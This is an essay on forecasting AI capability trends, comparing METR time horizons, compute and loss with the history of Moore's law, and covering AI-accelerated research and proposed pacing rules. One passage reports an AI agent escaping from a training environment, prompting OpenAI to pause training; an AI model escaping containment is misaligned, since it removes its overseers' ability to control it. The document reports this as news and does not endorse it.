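Horizons and training compute both grew at fairly steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used this to forecast what would happen to horizons if growth in compute slowed. In their model, a horizon depends on training compute and on the efficiency of algorithms, and researchers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms. If the logarithm of compute grows at a rate g, algorithms improve at a proportional rate λg, so

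growth rate of the horizon = a · (g + λg) = a(1 + λ) · g

where a is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if compute growing 5-fold a year goes with a doubling time of seven months, then 2.2-fold growth goes with 14 months. The model doesn't need separate values for a and λ, because the two historical trends give their combined effect.

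Based on OpenAI's projections of its compute, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. Many people expect the slowdown in compute growth behind this predicted delay.

Assuming a proportional link rules out the important possibility that AI systems take over research and improve algorithms faster without a matching increase in compute. The historical ratio has also changed since the model's data end. Horizons now double almost twice as fast as on the original trend, but growth in the compute of the largest training runs has not doubled. Early gains from reinforcement learning that took little compute may explain this, and help from AI may explain part of it. A slowdown in compute would probably still slow the growth of horizons, but the size of the delay is much less certain than the model's results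 imply.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more than software tasks. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty. Models from different years can therefore share one scale even if no single benchmark suits them all. However, a point on the index has no meaning outside it, whereas Nguyen and Fithian regard interpretable units as the main strength of METR's hours. Epoch AI dates a speed-up in the index to April 2024, about when growth in METR's horizons also sped up, so the acceleration is probably not limited to METR's tasks.

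In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on the company's internal data. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main measurement, which uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's broader estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

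Outsiders cannot check that explanation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. Even with full access, METR found several plausible interpretations for much of that evidence.

Techkoll reports that two public measures, the Epoch index and the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues used in METR's November update, have not broken from their trends the way OpenAI's perplexity has. A speed-up inside one company may not appear in an index of the best public models. The baseline could also exaggerate the speed-up. Claude Sonnet's pretraining loss was flat from mid-2024 to early 2025, so part of the later acceleration may be a recovery from a slow period.

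Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total rate of progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

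Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because they also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ · experiment compute^½

With experiment compute held fixed, doubling or tripling the pace of progress then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models.

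That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people's impressions of their own productivity are unreliable and the calculation is very sensitive to the exponent. The same speed-up would need 8 to 27 times the labour if labour had an exponent of one third instead of one half, but only about 3 to 5 times if the exponent were two thirds. The formula also includes experiment compute, so a slowdown in compute would hold back research even if AI supplied much more labour.

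### How forecasters changed their views

Forecasters have changed their views in both directions. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that there had been fairly compelling arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's was just over two hours, and he concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. Six months later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was above eight hours, and Cotra explained why a forecast slightly above the trend had been too low.

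The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research in 2027. In late 2025 the group pushed its forecast for automated coding back to the early 2030s, and in 2026 it moved its dates earlier again. After METR's assessment, Mowshowitz judged that research was accelerating several months ahead of the original scenario, but Naam calculated that the scenario's task horizons at 80% success were more than 110 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. Both could be right, because research can speed up before AI can reliably finish long tasks alone, as long as people divide up the work and check it.

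Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better models that further speed up research, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But this extrapolation extends a change in the growth rate, which takes more data to measure than the growth rate itself, and the low end of METR's range for that change is 1.3. Cotra's reasoning also implies that AI's contribution to research must keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

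## Whether the AI trends are self-fulfilling

The trend in training compute is at least partly self-fulfilling, because AI companies that expect bigger training runs to produce better models order more chips, which helps training compute keep rising. Trends in results, such as time horizons, are different because companies can't buy results directly.

### Expected scaling as a reason to spend

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the case for spending in the essay *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the scaling laws predicting this are accurate over many orders of magnitude. He saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

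The scaling laws alone don't justify that conclusion. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal gain in intelligence costs a constant multiple of the one before, which on its own is a reason to stop spending at some point. Altman's argument also depends on the economic value of each gain rising faster than its cost, and scaling laws provide no evidence for that.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a broader trend, a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the public's changing moods. Lockwood, who quotes him, compares this reading of the scaling laws to the way people reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold. Someone who believes in the broader trend has little reason to cut spending when one measure stalls. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies did keep growing quickly while the pretraining loss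 of OpenAI's models barely fell.

But companies had other reasons to buy chips in those years, including reasoning models and paying customers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and told investors in February 2026 to expect $175 billion to $185 billion that year. Its managers cited both AI research and unmet demand from cloud customers. Expected scaling is a documented reason for some of the spending, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

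### Four mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Chips | AI | Evidence that it drives the AI trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared schedule | Public roadmap for the whole industry | Nvidia's product plans | Good for hardware, none for abilities |
| Suppliers investing early | Prepared for the roadmap's dates | Long contracts for chips and power | Good |
| Fear of falling behind | Chipmakers tried to beat the dates | Developers watch close rivals | Good, from executives' own statements |
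| Research aimed at known gaps | Red cells in public tables | Each company's private priorities | Weak |

Nvidia's product plans are the nearest thing AI has to the chip industry's roadmap. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented new systems for each year through 2028 and said customers needed to plan land, power and capital well in advance. This helps data-centre builders much as the roadmap helped equipment makers. But it is one supplier's sales plan, and it covers only hardware. No public document sets a loss or time horizon for the industry's models to reach in 2028. Developers set such targets in private, so outsiders often can't tell when a company has missed one.

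Suppliers have also committed themselves years ahead. In October 2025 Google agreed to buy electricity for 25 years from a closed nuclear plant in Iowa, which its owner plans to restart in 2029. The same month, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price, in stages, as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD meets share-price targets. Such contracts make some growth in computing power likely even if optimism fades.

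Executives say openly that they fear falling behind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be better off slowing down together but each loses by slowing down alone. Chipmakers were in the same position in the 1990s.

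In AI, governments add to the pressure. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company at the front can lead others to adopt safer practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The evidence that AI trends are self-fulfilling is weakest for research aimed at known gaps. Chip engineers could look up in the industry's roadmap which problem threatened each generation of chips and fund work on it. AI developers train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks cover, which may help keep benchmark trends going. Published failures of AI models plausibly direct research money as the unsolved problems marked in the chip roadmap did, but the companies don't publish research budgets that would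 show it.

### When AI improves AI

Progress in chip design also reinforced itself, since engineers designed each generation with computers built from the previous one. This effect could be much stronger in AI, because AI models can do a growing share of the research. Amodei wrote, in a passage that Lockwood quotes, that the current generation of AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building the next. As of late November 2026, he still thought that models could not do this without human intervention, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

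This loop differs from a self-fulfilling forecast because progress could continue even after investors lose enthusiasm, if AI makes research cheaper and faster. But a strong loop would also change the growth rate, so it is a poor reason to expect the old trend to continue.

### What expectations cannot fix

Chipmakers' belief in faster clocks could lead them to fund research into faster transistors, but it couldn't lower the power those transistors used. Similarly, investors' expectations affect how many chips an AI developer can buy, but how much a model improves with each tenfold increase in compute depends on the training method, the data and the task.

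If the improvements disappoint, spending can fall surprisingly fast because of what economists call the accelerator effect. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and buyers want 250 a year later, so they buy 150. If they want another 2.5-fold increase the next year, they buy 375. If they want only a 1.5-fold increase, they buy 125, fewer than the year before, even though the total still grows. If they want no increase, they buy only replacements.

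Chip sales would therefore show a loss of confidence first. The largest training run could keep growing for longer, because a developer can devote a larger share of its existing chips to that run.

Amodei made a similar point from the buyer's side in Dwarkesh's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Asked whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power, given how soon it expected very powerful AI, he answered that a company has to order data centres well before the revenue arrives, and that misjudging revenue growth by even a year could bankrupt it. Long contracts can delay a fall in spending, but they also commit a buyer to years of payments even if its revenue falls short.

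Investors have so far accepted a lot of uncertainty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Such valuations depend on years of continued growth, so modest disappointments could make them fall a long way.

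### Forecasts that lead people to slow down

The same extrapolation can also be self-defeating if people dislike what it predicts and act to change the trend. Amodei has used the trend this way since at least June 2026, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. That month Anthropic also called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

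On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures within days, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories were worried about intense competition combined with automated research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a request to prepare. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

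In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. On 12 September Amodei published a first essay on pacing. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed its direction within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

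Amodei made more specific proposals on 30 November, outlining a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

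Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They suggested perplexity as a measure, despite its known weaknesses. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

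### A speed limit is not a roadmap

Nobody had to enforce the chip roadmap, because competition rewarded companies that beat its dates. Companies would also gain by exceeding an agreed speed limit, so somebody has to detect and punish violations, including those that happen entirely inside a company. Embedded evaluators could help detect them, since they would have access similar to that of employees.

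Rivals who agree to hold back better products would also probably need much stronger protection from antitrust suits than the chip consortia had, because the delay can hurt customers. Amodei favors legislation, writing that the only way to ensure universal compliance "is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls this regulatory capture. In his view, large companies can absorb the fixed costs of the rules, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. This is a serious objection to rules that cover every model. It is weaker against rules limited to frontier developers, though small models can also be dangerous if anyone can download and modify them.

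China is a harder problem. Critics of the September proposals argued that a slowdown would let less cautious rivals catch up. Amodei partly agrees, and wrote in September that the size of American companies' lead limits how far democracies can slow down. If that is right, a slowdown by the United States alone can last only as long as the lead allows, and a longer one would require an agreement with China.

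Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's evolving limits a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little.

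### What the companies have adopted

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for four levels of checks at each company, including outside evaluators and a board that can supervise independently. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means voluntary. VandeHei and Allen wrote on 2 December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

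In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and both have done so to some extent. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones.

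To estimate roughly how much such waits could affect the trend in time horizons, assume that a company finishes a new frontier model every 180 days, that each model brings the same gain, and that the whole wait is lost time.

| Wait after each model | Days between models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| 14 days | 194 | 3.9 months | 8.5-fold |
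| 60 days | 240 | 4.8 months | 5.7-fold |
| 90 days | 270 | 5.4 months | 4.7-fold |

The real effects would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. Even on these assumptions, the 14-day wait would be hard to detect in METR's data. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of rapid self-improvement before AI reached the capability levels he fears, and six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days could cut the growth rate by a quarter to a third, which would greatly affect a forecast of several years.

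Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, but its effect on the trend is small. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it lowers the horizon on a given date by about 23%, far less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. Investors did not seem troubled either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay.

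Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. This pause could distort the data more, because METR's trend line uses release dates. If companies keep training stronger models but release them later, METR's line will flatten while progress inside the companies continues.

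## Warning signs before trend breaks

A flatter line on METR's chart could mean that progress has slowed or only that models were released later, and the chart alone can't show which. The chip industry's history suggests seven warning signs: a source of growth that is nearly used up, cost or research effort that rises with each step, linked trends that diverge, schedule delays, companies dropping out, a new measure replacing the old one, and targets that nobody knows how to meet.

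| Case | Sign | First appearance | Break | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Used-up source: wasted space on the chip | 1975 | 1975 | Under a year |
| Clock speed | No known solution: leakage | 1974 | 2004 | 30 years |
| Clock speed | Linked trends apart: voltage lags behind size | By 2001 | 2004 | At least 3 years |
| Clock speed | Used-up source: shorter steps per tick | 2001 | 2004 | 3 years |
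| Clock speed | Slipping dates: Intel cancels Tejas | May 2004 | November 2004 | 6 months |
| Transistor density | Rising research effort | Early 1970s | 2014 | About 40 years |
| Transistor density | Companies dropping out | After 2001 | 2014 | Up to 13 years |
| Transistor density | Slipping dates: EUV lithography | 2004 | 2014 | 10 years |
| Transistor density | Linked trends apart: gate length stalls | 2005 | 2014 | 9 years |
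| Transistor density | New measure: names lose touch with dimensions | About 2011 | 2014 | 3 years |
| Training compute, 3.4-month doubling | Rising cost | July 2018 | Late 2017 | None |

Most of these signs are little help in predicting when a trend will break, because their lead times range from zero to four decades. The forum post *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* gives an example. The 1995 and 2003 editions of Jan Rabaey's textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* warned, in the same sentence, that power consumption was rapidly becoming a dominant concern and that no new technology seemed ready to relieve it. A reader who took this to mean that clock speeds would soon stall would have been nine years early in 1995 and one year early in 2003. The post concludes that engineers knew about the limits long in advance but were much less sure whether anyone would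 find a way around them.

The most useful warning sign was that a source of growth had run out, because this indicated the size of the slowdown as well as its direction. Moore used it in 1975 to estimate the new rate. The roadmap committee could have made more use of it in 2001. Slides by Kahng include a scenario from the 2000 update that assumed no further gains from chip design. It projected clock speeds of 3.4 GHz in 2005, doubling every six years after that, which gives 8.6 GHz in 2013. That is too high by a factor of about 2.5, but the committee's official figure was too high by a factor of 5.5.

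Record-breaking products can hide early signs of a slowdown. According to a count published by the Electrochemical Society, components per chip doubled only every 17 months between 1965 and 1975. Moore's chart still showed them doubling every 12 months because its last point was a CCD memory well outside the mainstream. Anyone following ordinary memory chips could have seen growth slowing before Moore announced it.

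The table is also biased because it lists only signs found by looking back from known breaks. The same signs often appeared when no break was near.

### Four decades of rising effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling chip density on schedule had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher was contributing about an eighteenth as much to it. The paper found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity across other industries, products and firms.

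An 18-fold rise over about 43 years means that research effort doubled roughly every ten years. At that rate, it would have reached about two and a half times its starting level by 1985 and about seven times by 2000. Both figures would have looked alarming, yet transistor density kept doubling every two years until 2014. Rising effort shows that a trend depends on growing budgets, but it can't be used to predict when the trend will end, because the trend can continue as long as those budgets are funded.

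Comparing the cost of sustaining a trend with the money available should give a better warning than looking at cost alone. In October 2012 Scientific American reported a forecast that chip sales would rise from $315 billion that year to $380 billion in 2016, or about 5% a year. Research effort had been growing by about 7% a year and the cost of a new factory by about 19%. Mike Mayberry, an Intel vice president, told the magazine that the industry had been changing its technology every five or seven years for 40 years, with "no end in sight". Growth in transistor density slowed two years later. But this comparison could also have misled people, because chip sales fell sharply in 2001 without breaking the trend.

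Iwai (2009) judged the situation better. He noted that lithography costs were rising enormously and that new technologies were hard to develop, and he expected longer gaps between generations. He still thought transistors could keep shrinking for several generations, or 20 to 30 years.

### The expected end of optical lithography

The best-documented false alarm concerns optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto wafers. From 1977 onwards, experts confidently predicted that visible and ultraviolet light would soon reach its limit and that X-rays or electron beams would replace it, which some companies expected by the mid-1980s. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why the switch didn't happen.

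The prediction combined two formulas. One is the formula for the resolution, or finest printable feature, k · λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA the numerical aperture and k the process factor. The other gives the depth of focus, which is the margin for error in the height of the wafer:

depth of focus = 0.5 · λ / NA²

A wider lens prints finer lines but loses depth of focus faster than it gains resolution. Around 1980, chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. Everyone assumed that k was 1, so this requirement capped the numerical aperture at 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167. Experts also thought that wavelengths below 240 nanometres would be impractical. These assumptions put the resolution limit at 240 / 0.167, or about 1,440 nanometres.

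The table compares these assumptions with the best that chipmakers later got from a single exposure, using 193-nanometre light through water.

| Assumption | Limit around 1978 | Later value | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 240 nm | 193 nm | 1.2 times |
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 1.35 | 8 times |
| Process factor k | 1.0 | 0.25, its floor | 4 times |
| Finest feature | 1,440 nm | 36 nm | 40 times |

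The experts had the physics right and were nearly right about the wavelength, which they regarded as the only practical route to finer features. But almost all of the 40-fold improvement came from changes in the aperture and k, which they had treated as fixed. The lens limit partly reflected the machines of the time, which used mirrors that were hard to build with a wider aperture. Nikon and Canon then made breakthroughs in glass lenses. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus only equal to the resolution, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better light-sensitive coatings and tighter process control lowered k. Henderson concluded that people in the industry had mistaken the current performance of parts, suppliers and customers for absolute limits.

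The alarm led IBM alone to spend over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, an effort that, according to SemiWiki, rested mostly on the false assumption that optical methods would stop at 0.25 micrometres. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying.

Experts then repeated the mistake with smaller limits. In 1994, Henderson reported that they put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres and that, at the current pace, a replacement was three to four years away. In a trade magazine, Griff Resor recalled a roadmap in which optical lithography had two more generations and six more years, and added that it "didn't last long". Levinson (2002) was more careful in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*. He expected chipmakers to need a new technology from 45 nanometres "without some invention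 that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced", and printing through water was such an invention.

### How many alarms came true

People have predicted the end of Moore's law so often that, in a joke repeated in McLellan's *The Economist on the End of Moore's Law* (2016), their number doubles every two years. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS*, a chapter from the French research institute CEA-LETI, notes that technical papers had declared barriers at 1 micrometre, then 100 nanometres, then 10, and reports that all these claims had proved wrong. Around 2004, a widely shown chart had the share of working chips falling with each new generation, but yields were good five generations later. According to Semiconductor Engineering, some extrapolations from the chart did not account for manufacturers adding layers more slowly than before and reducing the defects in each layer.

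HPCwire reports that the committee complained in its final international semiconductor roadmap that publications claiming the end of Moore's law had appeared every five to ten years since the 1980s. It said observers had mistaken the end of one scaling method for the end of the law. That was often true, but this explanation makes the law almost impossible to refute, since any new method of improving chips can count as its continuation.

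Disagreement about the definition of Moore's law also makes recent warnings hard to judge. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, in September 2022 Jensen Huang of Nvidia considered the law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, did not. Huang was right if the law means doubling every two years, but Gelsinger had a case if it means continued exponential growth. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, had declared it over after fifty years, comparing a transistor to a pile of sand that engineers had halved until only one grain was left. He was right that the old pace had ended, but his comparison overstated how little room was left, since by one count TSMC's densest process of 2025 fits about eight times as many transistors into the same area as Intel's best process of 2014.

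Ten alarms are specific enough to score.

| Alarm | What it predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1975 | Doubling every two years by 1980 | Right, but the change came sooner |
| Lithography experts, about 1978 | Optical limit at 1.4 micrometres | Wrong |
| Lithography experts, 1994 | Optical limit at 0.2 micrometres | Wrong |
| Roadmap, 1999 | Three years between generations | Wrong |
| Roadmap, 1999 and 2001 | Possible wall at 100 nanometres | Wrong |
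| Roadmap, 2001 | Three years between generations | Wrong |
| Roadmap, 2001 | Clock speed no longer doubles each generation | Right, but far too mild |
| Iwai, 2009 | Longer gaps between generations | Right |
| Roadmap, 2010 | Density doubles every three years after 2013 | Right, but slightly too mild |
| Roadmap, 2016 | Shrinking ends in 2021 | Wrong |

Four of the ten alarms came true, but that share isn't a reliable estimate of how often alarms are right. Nobody kept a register of them, histories preserve the most embarrassing failures and the most impressive successes, and six of the ten came from one committee. The true share could be much lower, because most casual predictions that a trend would end were too vague to score.

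All four alarms about a particular limit were wrong, while four of the six about slower growth were right. Ten cases can't prove a rule, but there is a plausible reason for the pattern. Engineers can usually get around a particular limit, but the extra work or expense slows growth. The roadmap's 2010 update was the best of the group, with a date within about a year of the break. But the committee had predicted a return to three-year generations at least twice before, so a reader in 2010 had good reason to ignore the update.

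### The same signs in AI

| Sign | Training compute | Loss | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used-up source of growth | Yes, longer training runs | Possibly, a research backlog | Possibly, cheap reinforcement learning |
| Rising cost or effort | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Linked trends apart | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slipping dates | Yes, partly by choice | No public schedule | No public schedule |
| Companies dropping out | Not clearly | Not clearly | Not clearly |
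| New measure | Fewer disclosures | Perplexity | Larger task suites |
| No known solution | Not quite | Not clearly | Tasks that need judgement |

Training compute shows the most warning signs. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of its growth, and extending them further should stop being worthwhile around 2027. This type of sign worked best for chips, and here it implies that growth will slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. The argument against a larger slowdown is that the number of chips, the biggest source of growth, has no such ceiling.

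Cost is rising much faster for AI than it did for chips. At 3.5-fold a year, the cost of the largest training run increases 18-fold in about two years and four months, whereas the chip industry had four decades to absorb an 18-fold rise in research effort. AI revenue has also grown quickly so far, and Carey's early warning about cost shows that rising cost is a poor guide to exactly when a trend will break. Still, a trend that gets expensive this quickly leaves fewer years for false alarms.

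No known training run has exceeded the size of Grok 4's since July 2025, even though the leading developers' total computing power has kept multiplying. A larger run may exist that nobody has disclosed. Clock speeds stalled for physical reasons while transistor counts kept rising, but the stall in run size is at least partly the developers' choice. Anthropic's next pretraining run also slipped by six weeks, but the company chose the delay for safety reasons.

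There is less evidence of companies dropping out. Five American model developers signed the White House accord in September 2026, and several Chinese companies are still competing. But OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's chips, which might be the start of concentration. No site now planned could accommodate the power and chips for a 2030-scale run, but linking sites is a known, if difficult, solution, so this problem would probably be yellow rather than red in the roadmap's colours.

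One warning sign for the loss trend is that OpenAI's steep improvement in 2026 may have come from a backlog of unused research, which would eventually run out, though the fall in loss had not visibly slowed by November. Rising compute requirements are not a useful warning, because the scaling law has always implied that each equal percentage cut in loss takes the same multiple of compute. Loss and capability scores have also diverged in both directions, so a break in one trend no longer reliably warns of a break in the other.

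Growth in task length may also depend on a source that will run out, the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a forum post, predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold a year while pretraining stays level, it catches up in two years. After that, it can't grow much faster than the whole compute budget. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when task length was still growing about tenfold a year, but the prediction also covers 2027.

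The growing gap that Naam found between benchmark horizons and work inside OpenAI and Google is the clearest case of linked trends diverging. Impossible tasks might explain the gap's size but not its growth. Newsroom America reported that models did badly at open-ended work in METR's November update, and such work is the closest thing to a target with no known solution. But a first test can't show a trend, and early models were also poor at the coding tasks on which they later improved fastest.

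By this count every AI trend has several warning signs. So did transistor density in 2005, nine years before it slowed.

### Worn-out measures and real slowdowns

A change of measure is an ambiguous warning sign, because people replace measures that have run out of range as well as measures that have stopped improving. The old measure's record usually shows which happened. If the measure was saturated, scores were still rising at their old pace when people dropped it, and the best were close to the maximum. After a real slowdown, scores on the old measure stall far below any maximum, and the new measure tracks something else. Processor makers switched from clock speed to throughput after a real slowdown, since the gigahertz scale has no maximum that would have kept them from reporting 10 GHz.

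METR's changes to its tasks look like a sign of saturation. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build much longer ones. The strongest models were already solving most of the longest tasks, and the trend was speeding up.

Even an honest replacement can hide a later slowdown, because it breaks the comparison with the past. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. METR did not re-estimate the models from before 2023, so nobody can compare the two versions' growth rates over the whole period. It also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, the reported horizons of the newest models are too long. Timing people on longer tasks is also slow, since two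 people each attempting 50 tasks of 32 hours would need 3,200 hours in total. Kinniment and colleagues rightly mention the difficulty of measurement in their title, but that difficulty is a sign of fast progress and does not indicate whether progress is about to slow.

Perplexity is harder to classify. OpenAI published its models' losses only after they had begun to fall steeply, following more than three years of slow improvement. It had good reasons to propose the measure, since benchmarks saturate quickly. But a company that can choose when to publish a chart is likely to do so when the chart looks impressive, so a forecaster should expect the next few years to look less steep. Developers have stopped publishing training compute, by contrast, so outsiders lost that measure without getting a new one.

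### Signs of an upward break

Most of the seven signs point to a slowdown, yet the largest recent errors in AI forecasting came from trends that sped up. Earlier cases suggest that a new method, a stated goal or a barely used resource can precede an acceleration. The cost of DNA sequencing fell much faster after new machines replaced the old method. American chipmakers adopted the goal of a two-year cycle before they achieved it. Compute for the largest AI systems rose sharply after 2012, when researchers who had been training on one or two chips found that they could use hundreds.

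The 2024 acceleration met at least one of these conditions. Reinforcement learning used very little compute, so developers could multiply that compute many times without raising their total costs much. But few outsiders could have known how well that would work, and the most visible sign, OpenAI's first reasoning model, came after the April 2024 break in Epoch AI's index.

METR mentioned a possible speed-up in its original study in March 2025, but on only a handful of models. Its larger task suite confirmed the speed-up in January 2026, 21 months after Epoch AI's date for the break. Over 21 months, a horizon that doubles every four months ends up nearly five times as long as one that doubles every seven. A forecaster who waited for firm evidence before updating would have underestimated the horizon by that factor.

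The later acceleration inside Anthropic surprised even people who had written a scenario about it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the size of AI's contribution "very unexpected". They forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. By November all of them expected it in 2027 unless developers chose to slow down substantially. They relied on METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and EconoTimes notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause.

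The group described the mechanism in *AI 2027* and then moved its forecast dates back. Chip industry experts could likewise name the cause of a downward break years ahead and still misjudge when it would matter.

### What to watch

The thresholds below are rough judgements, and a single quarter or model should not be enough to trigger any of them. For time horizons, the date a model finished training is better than its release date, if the developer discloses it.

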